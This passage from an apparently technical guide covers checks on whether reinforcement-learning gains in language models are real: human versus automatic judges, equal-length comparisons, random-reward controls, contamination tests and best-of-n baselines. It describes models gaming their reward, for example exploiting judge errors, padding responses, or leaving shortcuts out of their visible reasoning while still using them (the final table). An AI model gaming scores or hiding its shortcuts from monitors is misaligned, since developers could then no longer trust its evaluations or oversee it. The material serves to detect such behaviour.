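The same pairs can test the automatic evaluator. If it prefers the trained model on 80% of them and people prefer that model on 55%, the evaluator's other results for the model are probably too favourable. The pairs should come from late checkpoints, when the policy has had the most training in which to learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses. If the developer uses the human verdicts to choose a checkpoint, the final result needs a fresh sample, because the selection biases the result on the first one.

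### Comparing responses of equal length

Length needs a separate test because training often makes responses longer and many judges reward longer responses. In the rubric dropout study, the 8-billion-parameter model trained without dropout hit the length limit on every response to the science prompts late in training. Filtering the training pairs by length limits the problem but doesn't show whether the finished model is better at the same length.

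The simplest check is to recompute the win rate using only pairs with similar lengths, say within 10% of each other. If the trained model wins 62% of all pairs but only 51% of these, most of its advantage comes with extra length. If training has made responses several times longer, few pairs will qualify, and those will contain the trained model's unusually short responses. Asking both models for the same number of words avoids this selection, though it also tests how well they follow the instruction. In some tasks, a longer response is better because it covers more, so raters should also say whether the added material is useful.

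### Control runs with useless rewards

A model can improve during training for reasons unrelated to the score. One control run repeats the training with the same prompts, algorithm and number of steps, but replaces the score with random numbers. A second control rewards only the right format, such as putting the final answer in a box. The real score's contribution is the improvement beyond what these controls produce.

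The best-known example is *Spurious Rewards* (2025), by Shao, Li and colleagues, which Mahmoud and colleagues cite as a reason to distrust gains in the training score. It reports these gains for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500:

| Reward | Gain in accuracy, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Gold answers | 29.1 |
| Deliberately wrong answers | 24.1 |
| Random numbers | 21.4 |
| Correct format only | 13.8 |

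Rewards based on gold answers improved the score by less than eight points more than random rewards did. Shao and colleagues traced much of the gain from useless rewards to the model's existing tendency to write Python code as part of its reasoning. It did this in about 65% of responses before training, and those responses were more accurate. Training raised the share to over 90%, even with useless rewards. The effects of random rewards should cancel out on average, but the clipping in GRPO treats likely and unlikely tokens differently and can reinforce what the model already tends to do. Llama and OLMo models gained little or nothing from such rewards.

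This weakens some of the evidence for label-free scores. Li and colleagues raised the same model's accuracy on the same test by 21.2 points by rewarding sequence probability, almost exactly the gain from random rewards. The two studies used different settings, so the match may be a coincidence, but a random-reward run by Li and colleagues would have shown whether rewarding sequence probability mattered. When a developer can't run the controls, results on a second model family are a useful safeguard.

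For the council summaries, one could train a control model with a reward for only headings and a fixed length. If an evaluator likes its summaries as much as those from the model trained with the full rubric, training with the full rubric probably did little to improve the content.

### Test questions the model has seen before

A related problem is contamination, where test questions appeared in the pre-training text. Fine-tuning can then make a model better at recalling answers, which looks like better reasoning. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. The model reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, while Llama 3.1 8B did so in 3.8%.

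Developers can run this completion test on their own benchmarks. They can also test the model on questions published after its pre-training ended, or change the numbers in old questions and recompute the answers. If a gain disappears on the new questions, the original benchmark overstated it. Developers should test both the original and trained models on the new questions, because a lower score may only mean that those questions are harder.

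### The untrained model's best sample

The last comparison uses no training. The original model writes several candidates for each test prompt, and the same score picks the best. If the trained model's single response is no better than this pick, training has at most taught the model to produce the kind of response the score would have picked anyway. That can still be useful, since generating one response takes less computation than generating several. In the self-feedback experiments, for example, PPO made Qwen's single responses on GSM8K as accurate as the highest-confidence response out of ten from the untrained model.

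The comparison can also reveal a bad score before training begins. A developer samples 64 candidates per prompt, picks the highest-scoring response from the first 2, 4, 8 and so on, and has an independent evaluator grade each pick. If those grades rise and then fall as the pool grows, the score is already unreliable for the responses it ranks highest, and training would make the policy produce more responses like them.

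When training uses rubrics, another baseline is the original model with the criteria in its prompt. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, the panel gave the original model 0.75 in medicine and 0.65 in science when its prompt contained the rubric, higher than the trained policies scored without it at any checkpoint in the weak-judge runs. Ordinary users don't supply a rubric, but a general instruction based on the most common criteria takes little effort to add, and a trained model should at least beat the original model given that instruction.

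### Symptoms and responses

| Symptom | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The training score rises while an independent evaluator's score falls | The policy is exploiting the judge's errors | Return to the evaluator's best checkpoint and use a stronger judge |
| Judges prefer the trained model with the rubric and the original without it | The rubric omits errors, padding or irrelevance | Attack and repair the rubric, and have people compare a sample |
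| The same headings, phrases or self-praise appear in response to unrelated prompts | A generic criterion or a bias in the judge | Remove the criterion or use dropout, and test the judge with and without the phrase |
| The advantage disappears at equal length | The score rewards length | Penalise padding and limit length differences |
| Different problems get the same final answer | Collapse under a vote or confidence score | Stop earlier or add an outside check |
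| Random or format-only rewards produce a similar gain | Existing habits or memorised test questions | Use new questions and a second model family |
| The reasoning mentions fewer shortcuts, but tests still find them | The score includes the reasoning | Score only the final answer and monitor the reasoning separately |
| Repeated runs develop very different behaviour | The score has too few criteria or too many ties | State the criteria and check that the score separates candidates |
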